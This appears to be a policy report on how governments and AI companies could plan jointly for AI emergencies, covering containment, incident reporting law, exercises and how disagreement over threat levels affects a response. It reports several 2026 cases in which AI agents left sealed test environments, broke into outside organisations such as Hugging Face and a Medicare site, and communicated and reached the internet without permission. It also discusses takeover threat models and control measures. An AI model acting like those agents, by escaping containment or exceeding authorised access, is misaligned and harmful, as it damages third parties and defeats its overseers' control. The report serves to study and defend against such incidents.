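Containment may leave an AI system intact, so if officials reconnect everything too early, they may have to contain it again. Gruetzemacher therefore wants them to remove the threat before they restore services. This could take a long time, while the harm from the shutdown grows every day. For example, if a hospital has generator fuel for three days but engineers need five to check the local power station, the plan must provide for either delivering more fuel or reopening part of the grid before the check is complete.

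Supplies of food, medicine and power determine how long a government can keep a shutdown in place. Gruetzemacher would start with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, although he says no state has acted on their findings. He also mentions natural gas for cold countries in winter. He doubts that existing government plans would cope with a national shutdown.

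Gruetzemacher argues that these preparations would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when needed. A president who expects thousands of deaths from lost power may wait too long, but could act sooner knowing that hospitals can manage for a week. He adds that credible preparations might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. This is much more speculative, because it assumes that the system weighs its chances and believes the threat. Making shutdowns less harmful might also tempt leaders to order them when they shouldn't, so these preparations strengthen the case for strict triggers.

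### What to tell the public

The proposals give less guidance on public communication. Gruetzemacher includes no separate step for it, and Zhang and colleagues mention only that companies may need to report incidents to the public as well as to regulators. But the Robot Insurgency players recognised that a government needs a message ready before it knows all the facts.

The government's first public statement should tell people what to do, such as store water and leave delivery robots alone, without claiming to know who caused the attack. If the government has restricted networks, it will also need radio, printed notices or loudspeakers. In a joint plan, each government should show the other its statement before releasing it, if time allows. A minister in country A who blames "foreign hackers" to calm the public may convince country B's generals that A is preparing to retaliate.

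### Recovery and inquiry

Gruetzemacher recommends restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. He would judge a recovery partly by whether it leaves people able to change course later. For example, he would consider a recovery inadequate if electricity were restored but a handful of officials or one company kept emergency powers.

After an incident, Zhang and colleagues want a *blameless postmortem*, an inquiry that looks for what failed without punishing the people involved. Companies would then update their safety policies and rehearse the incident in later exercises. Software companies often use such inquiries because engineers speak more openly when they do not fear for their jobs. After deaths in a dozen countries, however, families and prosecutors will want to know who was responsible. A plan could separate the two purposes by creating a technical inquiry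 whose interviews courts cannot use as evidence, while letting prosecutors gather their own evidence. Both governments would need to change their laws before the crisis for witnesses to trust that protection.

### The objection that no response could work

Some people think contingency planning is misplaced because no response could work against an AI far more capable than people. Such a system could foresee the plan and would probably act only when it expected to win. By the time anyone noticed, it would be too late to do anything useful. On this view, only prevention matters, and a contingency plan could even do harm by reassuring people enough to let developers build the system. Gruetzemacher blames the assumption that no response could work for the lack of research on response, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of halting the development of superhuman AI.

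Part of the objection is hard to dispute. No plan can rescue people once they are extinct, an outcome that Stix and colleagues include under strict loss of control. Vermeer's assessment also suggests that governments have no reliable way to stop a very capable AI once it has spread.

But many of the worst cases could begin without such a system. Criminals might use an ordinary model to attack power stations, or an agent no cleverer than its operators might copy itself to a few hundred machines. Even a highly capable system that has just escaped may still depend on computers its developer can identify, in which case a response could succeed, but only if it were fast. Stix and colleagues also argue that prevention can never be complete, because they expect occasional ordinary malfunctions even if developers learn to make AI systems share human aims.

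The strength of this reply depends on whether dangerous systems will fail visibly before they become too powerful to stop. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, which would leave time to notice and respond. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that capabilities may improve in sudden jumps, so the first serious failure might involve a system that nobody can contain. Nobody can settle this in advance, and the reply becomes weaker as AI systems become more capable.

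Gruetzemacher makes a more ambitious proposal, in which engineers would identify the situations from which people could never regain control and redesign infrastructure to make recovery possible, even at great cost. Robots, for example, might stop working unless they regularly received a coded authorisation from equipment that people control. Power stations would keep a physical off switch that no software could override, and restarting them would require two people on site. These measures are meant to rely on physical and mathematical limits that hold however intelligent an opponent is.

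This could also help in other emergencies. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an essay on a similar RAND proposal, points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence would also protect against a rogue state or a company that tried to seize power with AI, and would reduce the danger from open-weight models. But engineers would have to find every important weakness across much of the world's infrastructure before a superintelligence appeared. Gruetzemacher does not know which organisation could manage a project of that size.

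The objection is therefore a good reason to spend more on prevention than on response, but not to go without a plan. Preparing phone lists, fuel supplies and off switches need not make prevention harder, as long as nobody treats them as permission to take greater risks.

### One incident, from the first hour to the seventh day

Suppose Countries A and B, Company A and Company B have all signed a joint plan. Company A's agent escapes from a test at midnight and reaches servers that Company B rents out in Country B. The same data centre also holds machines belonging to B's military. The first day might go like this:

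| Hour | Decision | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company A's engineer sees data leaving a sealed test and suspends the model | Nobody's |
| 1 | Company A sends Government A a first report | Nobody's, because its lawyers approved the format last year |
| 2 | Company A asks for the isolation of the servers that received the data | Company B's |
| 3 | Government A warns Government B and wants to include the company's records | Company A's, for the records |
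| 5 | Plants fail in a dozen countries, and their owners disconnect them from outside networks | Nobody's |
| 6 | Government A proposes treating the incident as Class 1 in both countries | Government B's |
| 8 | Government A asks for the isolation of the whole data centre | Government B's and Company B's |
| 10 | A laboratory that both sides trust prepares to inspect Company A's stop command | Company A's and both governments' |
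| 12 | Government A drafts a joint public statement that blames neither state | Government B's |
| 14 | The laboratory approves the stop command for use on the servers | Government B's and Company B's |
| 18 | Investigators trace another copy of the agent to Country C, which never signed the plan | Government C's |
| 24 | Government A considers restricting networks across the region | Every government in the region |

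Nine of these twelve decisions need someone else's consent. The first comes at hour 2, before any plant has failed, when Company B has little reason to inconvenience a paying customer. A plan can decide in advance what happens if consent doesn't arrive. Company B's rental contracts might allow it to isolate any machine after a credible warning from another signatory. When it signs the plan, Company A could agree to let its government share certain records abroad.

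The decision at hour 8 is harder to settle beforehand. Isolating the building would probably stop the agent there, but it would also disconnect B's military during an attack that might have come from A. B's generals could reasonably suspect that the request was intended to do this. The plan might therefore let Government B choose a narrower measure, such as isolating only the floors with rented machines, if it acts within an hour and lets an agreed inspector confirm it. In this example, B takes that option, and the stop command works at hour 14.

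Country C refuses at hour 18, since it has promised nothing and has only A's word that the agent is dangerous. At hour 24 the two governments decide against restricting networks, because the plants are now being run by hand and no more have failed.

On day 2, owners use offline backups to restore the plants that supply hospitals. They don't need anyone else's agreement to do this, but they may not reconnect to outside networks until both governments confirm that the agent is gone. On day 3, Government C's own experts examine the records, confirm the danger and persuade their government to isolate the machines. It might have consented two days earlier if it had seen the plan before the crisis.

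Company B asks to reopen the isolated floors on day 4. Governments A and B must both consent, because a surviving copy could attack plants in either country. Government A wants three more days of checks, which it does not have to pay for. The plan's compromise is to restart the machines in a restricted mode and share the cost of the delay.

By day 6, Company A wants to sell the model again. Government A has the legal power to allow it, but Government B insists on a veto, and the plan's drafters never settled whether it should have one. They could have given Government B the right to see the evidence that the fault is fixed, rather than a veto, since Government A is unlikely to let a rival decide what its companies may sell.

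The joint inquiry opens on day 7. It needs both companies' logs and both governments' consent to interview staff, but B will not release anything from its military machines. The investigators may never be able to prove that the agent left those machines alone, so A has to decide whether to reconnect its power stations to a network that includes them.

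## What do companies and governments tell each other when something goes wrong?

When an AI agent does something its developer did not intend, the developer holds nearly all the evidence, including the logs and the model, and employs most of the people who understand them. A government can use its legal powers to order machines shut down and compel witnesses to testify, and its spies to find out what a rival state was doing at the time, but only once somebody tells it about the incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, describe a major gap between what companies and governments understand about AI and its risks, and see compulsory incident reports as one way to narrow it.

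Sometimes a developer does not know that its own AI agent caused an incident. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July 2026 attack on its systems, and on July 16 it announced that an AI agent was responsible, without saying whose. OpenAI had records that could have shown whose agent it was, but its staff did not connect their own agents to the attack until July 20, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If the target had been a power station, two governments could have spent those four days suspecting each other.

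### Why companies keep quiet

A developer that reports an incident may be giving prosecutors evidence against itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told KQED in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that if a foreign state had carried out the Hugging Face attack, Americans would probably call it cyber-espionage and a federal crime. After OpenAI published its account of the attack, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

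Trade secrets are another reason for silence. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so competitors would learn something about how OpenAI trains its models from a full account of its behaviour. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes executives at other AI companies publicly asking for those details. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

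Disclosing a failure can also damage a company's reputation more than silence would. Arnold and Llerena point out that reporting is mostly voluntary, and that companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that do not. In July, KQED found only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed containment failures. It warned that this did not prove the others had none, and Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

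Competition law adds a more technical difficulty, because a regulator may suspect a cartel if two rivals exchange details of unreleased models or agree to delay them. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some antitrust claims and lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. The act might not protect a company that warns a competitor about something other than a cyber threat, such as a model that has begun to deceive its testers.

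### Four tests of notification

Four cases from 2026 show how slowly such news can travel:

- OpenAI's agents, while taking a hacking test, left their sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.
- An OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics site.
- Models from several companies attacked real organisations during tests that a shared contractor had set up wrongly.
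- During a test at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers noticed a model making unusual data transfers.

| Case | When it happened | When somebody noticed | Who learned of it privately, and when | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13, after unauthorised activity inside OpenAI from May | OpenAI saw early signs in late May and had a decisive alert on July 19 | Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's role by July 21 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's role) |
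| Medicare portal | June 19, Australian time | By August 12 | Services Australia received an email on September 10 and read it on September 11; the prime minister's office knew by about September 19 | Late September |
| Shared contractor | From April, in Anthropic's case | By late July | The contractor reportedly told four companies in late July | July 30 (Anthropic); the others over about seven weeks |
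| UK AI Security Institute | July | During the test | OpenAI knew by mid-August | By mid-August |

In the Hugging Face case, most of the delay occurred inside OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but Axios reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, but the leaders in charge of it did not know how widely the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI took two days to identify and announce its role.

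A reporting deadline would have helped in May only if the team that saw the agents had realised it should report them. OpenAI now says that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its experience suggests that a reporting trigger must be clear to on-call staff as well as the company's lawyers.

The Medicare case went wrong later in the process. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released on November 23. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, but it did not write to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until September 10. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

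The email then went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. It said that an OpenAI model had found a way into the server without a password and that there was no evidence the model had seen patient records, and it offered a briefing. Staff read it almost 36 hours later. They first checked whether the vulnerability was real, as they might with any tip. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it often received hoaxes.

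The Australian government therefore added nine days of delay to OpenAI's four weeks. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called OpenAI's handling unacceptable, and said its chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted its procedures "were not up to scratch here". The released messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. A company and a government can disagree about who should announce a breach first, even when both want the public to know.

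On September 9, the day before the email, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Dean Ball as saying that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. OpenAI published one a week later, along with six reports of misbehaving models, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware suggests that OpenAI left it out because the company puts cases affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. It is sensible to wait until a website's owner has fixed a weakness before publicising it, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the owner, who needs to know about the weakness to fix it.

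The evidence about the shared contractor is weaker. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), a reposted commentary, says that Irregular, an Israeli company, ran tests with live internet access while telling the models they were in a simulation, and that it notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in late July. However, it counts the Hugging Face attack among Irregular's tests, while Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI says the two were separate. The dates for Anthropic are firmer. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed its cases on July 30 and that the faulty tests went back to April.

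If Freedom Bunker is right about the notifications, the contractor knew of a common cause before the public did. People outside the companies saw what looked like unrelated escapes. A joint announcement could have prevented the misunderstanding, but four competitors would have had to agree on its wording.

The government learned of the problem fastest in the British case because its own body was running the test and did not have to wait for a company to report it. This is a good argument for letting governments test models themselves, although it would not tell them about tests that companies run alone. The table also includes only cases that became public. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

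### What the law would have required

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same definition of these incidents. The European Union has rules for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply.

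| Rule | What counts as an incident | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after a loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, under the conditions discussed below | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
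| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU rules and code | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the type of incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also contrasts New York's single deadline with the tiered deadlines elsewhere. The definitions matter more than the deadlines, because a company has no deadline to meet if the law doesn't cover the incident.

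California's emergency office said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" under the state's AI law, Mission Local reports. Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, and the threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

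Only the category for deceptive models plausibly fit the incident. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to evade controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They think the requirement of greater catastrophic risk would be the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

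This last condition makes the duty partly circular, because a developer must already know that an incident reveals a serious danger before it has to report the facts others would need to judge that danger. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in dangerous fields, or that expose a security failure. The Hugging Face attack would meet all three criteria.

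The Medicare breach would probably fall outside California's definition too, because it caused no injuries and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen personal records. New York's law would have required reports of the same cases as California's, but sooner. Both laws impose duties only on developers, according to CSIS, so neither would have applied to the British institute or required Irregular to report a fault it had found at four companies.

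The EU's code would have been the most likely to cover the Hugging Face attack, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, which companies must report within five days. The break-ins by Anthropic's models at three outside organisations might also qualify. The Medicare breach is more doubtful, because the files held aggregate statistics and programme settings. It is also unclear how far the rules apply to a research model that its developer never intended to sell, and the EU could not yet enforce them in July.

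If all three deadlines had applied from the day OpenAI knew what its agents had done, OpenAI would have met them all for Hugging Face but missed them all for Medicare. For Hugging Face, that day was July 20, so the deadlines would have been July 23 in New York, July 25 in the EU and August 4 in California. OpenAI announced its role on July 21. For Medicare, the day was August 12 at the latest, so the deadlines would have been no later than August 15, 17 and 27. OpenAI did not write to Australia until September 10.

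But even a company that met all three deadlines would not have had to tell Australia. The reports go to the governments that wrote the rules, wherever the victims are. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Until those governments have their own laws, they depend on the company to tell them voluntarily or on another government to pass the news on.

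Governments can find it difficult to pass on what companies tell them about AI risks. California requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the law, only people with a specific need to know may see these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing such information when the federal government would take the lead in a national security emergency. The EU's AI Act does allow European authorities to share information with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement.

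### What a useful report would say

Existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, which would not help an official decide whether to isolate a data centre. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would want to know, including how hard it was for the models to escape, whether the company had seen similar behaviour before, how long it took to notice, and whether any harm was continuing. In an emergency, they would accept a simple notice first and a fuller report later, so that engineers can keep working to contain the agent.

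OpenAI's own report answered many of these questions, but it came out on August 26, almost six weeks after the attack became public. The company also let two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate a limited period, which Mission Local gives as June 26 to July 13 and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as July 7 to 13. Neither period includes the warning signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. A government that relied on their report would learn much more about the agents than about whether the company could handle the next incident.

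OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as wanting developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that description quite well. But OpenAI's staff did see some of the warning signs in May and June, so the law would have to specify whom staff must tell as well as require monitoring.

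A wider duty to report has drawbacks. California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. An office that received hundreds of minor reports might overlook the serious one, as Services Australia nearly did with a single email. Ziosi and colleagues include how to sort incoming reports among the decisions that California must make early. (One of them has since joined the emergency office, and another has joined Anthropic.) Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a duty to report arises only when a company assesses its risks, the company has a reason to assess them less carefully. They suggest minimum standards for the assessments and, in some cases, letting companies submit anonymous or combined reports.

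### Preparing together

The US government first rehearsed an AI incident with industry in June 2024, when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise for more than 50 experts. Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). The exercise simulated a cyberattack involving a critical AI system, which participants said would require a different response plan from an ordinary hack.

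In January 2025, CISA published a playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily share information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them, and what the agency does with that information. This is a helpful start for a joint plan because it settles some routine questions about contacts and confidentiality before an emergency.

There is little sign of the playbook in the public record of 2026. In its July statement on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (2026) names the security company CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research as partners, but mentions neither CISA nor the playbook. Its staff may still have used the playbook, since a spokesperson said that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. The 2024 exercise also concerned an attack on an AI system, whereas in the 2026 cases AI systems carried out the attacks, and the first person who needed a call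 was often a stranger, such as the manager of a Medicare website.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is broader but looser. President Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026) reports that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

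An outside auditor might have noticed in May what OpenAI's leaders missed, but whether that would have helped anyone else depends on whom the auditor was allowed to tell. If the findings go only to the company's board, the government still has to wait for the company to share them, as European officials did in their exercise with RAND.

### Rehearsing the aftermath

AI companies have privately rehearsed for the aftermath of a disaster, Curi reported for Axios in October. *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of that report, describes the most likely event as a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. The attack might begin with agents escaping from a company's tests or with criminals using a model already on sale. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

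The rehearsals seem to concern politics more than emergency response, and focus mainly on how to educate members of Congress quickly. Executives believe regulation cannot pass now, but they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. The companies' planners assume Democrats will try to shut AI down but struggle, partly because anyone can already download capable open-weight models. The account does not mention a regulator, a power company or a competitor taking part.

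Critics think this planning mainly protects the companies. Freedom Bunker calls the wish to shape later laws the most revealing part of the story. It also points out that a company that says only AI can stop rogue AI is recommending its own products. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, says in Axios that technology companies have long paid lobbyists to oppose what they support in public. He cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory audits in states including Massachusetts.

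OpenAI gives a more ordinary reason. A spokesperson said its teams discuss a range of scenarios that "are not treated as inevitable" to prepare for various circumstances. Anthropic declined to comment. Both explanations may be true. Any large company should plan for a disaster that could destroy it, and legislators will need the companies' technical advice.

Congress would be learning about the disaster from companies that might have caused it. After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local. Without such records, legislators could misunderstand what had happened. The Axios report mentions a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, in which a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*,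 a summary of the same report, attributes the campaign to "rogue AI agents". If Congress made that mistake after a catastrophe, it might pass strict rules for testing unreleased models when the problem was a criminal using models that anyone could download.

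## What happens to a joint plan when the parties disagree about how serious the threat is?

Even ministers in a single government can lose time arguing about whether they face an emergency. This happened in three exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. These exercises are the closest evidence on how disagreement affects a plan, although the players in each session belonged to one cabinet and had no rival to persuade.

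### Three cabinets with no threshold

Each session put 15 to 20 officials in the role of cabinet ministers and followed RAND's two-turn Day After format. In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The ministers' government has publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so they have some influence over the company. In the second turn, a competitor's open-weight model appears. It is as capable as FlowGPT and has few safety constraints, and the ministers' influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helps them.

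Shamir and colleagues report that the players had no clear trigger for treating the attacks as a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they faced instead of responding. Such a trigger is hard to set because cyberattacks happen every day. Even if the weekly number doubles and then doubles again, there is no particular week when the attacks become a matter for the cabinet rather than the police.

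The players also had no reliable way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they depended on a possibly biased assessment that the developer volunteered. A minister who trusted the company and one who did not could draw opposite conclusions from it. The government also had reason to avoid acting against the company, because it would have to admit a failure of oversight and turn on a firm it had treated as a strategic asset.

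Players also debated whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a few trusted allies or broadly, even with potential adversaries. Sharing it broadly would help more countries defend themselves but might expose the government's sources. Negotiations with other countries were too slow to help during the crisis.

Agreed escalation thresholds were among the priorities from the sessions. They would probably save time, but some of the argument would happen earlier, when the thresholds are set. If one minister wants to declare a crisis when attacks have disabled three hospitals and another would wait for thirty, they still have to settle on a number. Two rival governments have nobody who can choose for them, as a prime minister can for ministers in one cabinet.

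### What the parties may disagree about

Two governments that clash over an AI emergency may disagree about how likely it is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older study of 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters (people with a proven record of predicting events), put it at 0.12%.

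Other people agree that AI will cause harm but disagree about how much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress would raise the risk because society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to kill a tenth of humanity.

Experts also disagree about which harms are most worrying. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas of risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Only 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Random choices would have given every risk 12.5%. One government might therefore prepare mainly for cyberattacks while its partner prepares for a company or a state using AI to seize power.

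Governments may agree about the danger but disagree about who should bear the losses from responding to it. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) recounts how the United States pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting high-end lithography machines, which print the circuits on computer chips, to China. ASML, the Dutch company that makes them, opposed the ban. A Dutch official could have shared every American fear about Chinese AI and still objected that a Dutch company would lose the sales. The burden can also fall on people who have no vote. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended access by all foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so much of the burden fell on customers in other countries.

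The parties can also disagree about what caused the threat. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) describes a test of proposed criteria on ten incidents. One was a near miss involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear danger. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused person already knew some toxicology. A government that blamed the AI model would want its developer to restrict it, while one that blamed the person might leave the matter to the police. In the Robot Insurgency games that Smith and colleagues ran, whether players wanted to confront China or work with it depended on the cause they suspected.

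Finally, some disagreement may be feigned. Semafor's *Europe should build AI* mentions that some Europeans suspect AI companies of talking about catastrophe to advertise how powerful their products are. The columnist replies that many of the most senior people in AI were already worried in 2019, long before the industry had much to sell. This is a good answer to the charge that they invented the fear, but companies could still exaggerate it. A party can also pretend to be calmer than it is. FlowGPT's developer would have had a reason to do this, as would a government that hoped others would pay for the response.

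It helps to know which kind of disagreement is blocking a plan, because better evidence might settle a dispute about probability or cause, while a dispute about cost may need compensation. Much of that evidence is missing. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) argues that most work on AI and cyberattacks has tested what models could do for attackers, but that the more serious gap is in evidence of actual misuse, and each group involved sees only part of that evidence.

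### When a party would act

A simple model shows how two honest governments can receive the same warning and do opposite things. A party acts if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

*p* is the probability that the alarm is real, *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *r* is the share of that loss that acting would prevent, and *C* is the party's own cost of acting. The left side is the loss that acting would prevent on average.

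Suppose, for illustration, that a real emergency would cost each of two governments $2,000 billion. Acting together would avert half of that, or $1,000 billion each, and cost each government $50 billion in disrupted services. Each should therefore act once *p*, the probability that the alarm is real, exceeds 50/1,000, or 5%.

Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, Government A thinks 2% of such alarms are real and Government B thinks 0.1% are. Both then receive computer logs that seem to show an AI agent copying itself to outside servers. They agree that such logs turn up in 80% of real emergencies and 8% of false alarms, which makes the logs ten times as likely if the alarm is real.

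Out of 10,000 alarms, Government A expects 200 to be real and 9,800 to be false. It expects logs like these with 160 of the real alarms and 784 of the false ones, so about 17% of alarms with such logs (160 of 944) would be real. Government B expects only 10 real alarms and 9,990 false ones. It expects such logs with 8 of the real alarms and about 799 of the false ones, so only about 1% of alarms with such logs (8 of 807) would be real.

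| | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the evidence | 2% | 0.1% |
| Probability after the evidence | About 17% | About 1% |
| Loss it expects to avoid by acting | About $170 billion | About $10 billion |
| Cost of acting | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Decision | Acts | Refuses |

Neither government has reasoned badly or ignored the evidence. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise B's estimate to about 9%, and B would then act as well. The disagreement may therefore cause only a delay, but an agent that is copying itself could spread beyond reach in that time.

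The other disagreements can also prevent a joint response, even if both governments accept the 17% figure. If B expected a loss of only $200 billion, its threshold would be 50%. If B expected the full loss but a shutdown would cost it $200 billion, its threshold would be 20%. If B suspected that A's military was behind the attack, it would expect little benefit from working with A, so its *r* would be low.

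The model leaves a lot out, and nobody knows the loss or the share averted with any precision. Officials may reasonably refuse to put a price on extinction. In a confrontation between nuclear powers, the wrong action could do far more than $50 billion of damage.

### One veto or two triggers

If the plan requires unanimity, nothing happens until B agrees. With the numbers above, A would act on evidence that was 2.6 times as likely under a real alarm as under a false one, but B would need evidence that was about 53 times as likely. The plan therefore has B's threshold. Adding more governments cannot lower it, and a single new member more sceptical than B will raise it.

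The plan could instead let either government trigger the joint response. Government A would then decide for both on weaker evidence, and more of that evidence would come from false alarms. Suppose both governments must shut down their data centres whenever logs like these appear, and 100 alarms occur.

If A is right about how common real emergencies are, the rule leads to between nine and ten shutdowns on average, about eight of them needless. They cost each government about $470 billion and avert about $1,600 billion in losses. If B is right, there are about eight shutdowns, nearly all of them needless, and each government spends about $400 billion to avert about $80 billion in losses. Which voting rule is better depends on who is right, and the governments cannot settle that question.

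False alarms would become more likely as more governments were able to raise them, even if all the governments agreed about the threat. If each of five governments had an independent 2% chance of raising a mistaken alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. After the false missile warning of 1979, commanders only had to recall some aircraft. Reconnecting a country's hospitals and banks would take much longer, and a sceptical government might leave the plan after two needless shutdowns.

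B's refusal can also change what A does. Suppose that without B's help, A could avert only 10% of its own losses, because most of the infected servers are in B. A's threshold then rises from 5% to 25%, and at 17% A gives up too. So a plan can fail even when one member believes the warning and wants to respond.

If A can avert much of the harm by itself, B has a reason to pretend to doubt the threat. Suppose B privately agrees that the chance of the worst case is 17%, and that A's action alone would avert 40% of B's losses. Joining in would raise this to 50%, which is worth about $34 billion to B on average but would cost B $50 billion. B would do better to let A pay and to express doubt, which looks the same from outside as honest scepticism.

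### How wide the real spread is

Real estimates of the worst outcomes differ by much more than the factor of 20 between A and B. The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares its results with those from an audience at Harvard. Individual estimates go higher. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Geoffrey Hinton's figure comes from *Politico*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a Politico article.

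| Who | Event | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026 (median), if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | 0.08% by 2030; 2% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, 2026 (median), if AI progress is rapid | The same | 1% by 2030; 10% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
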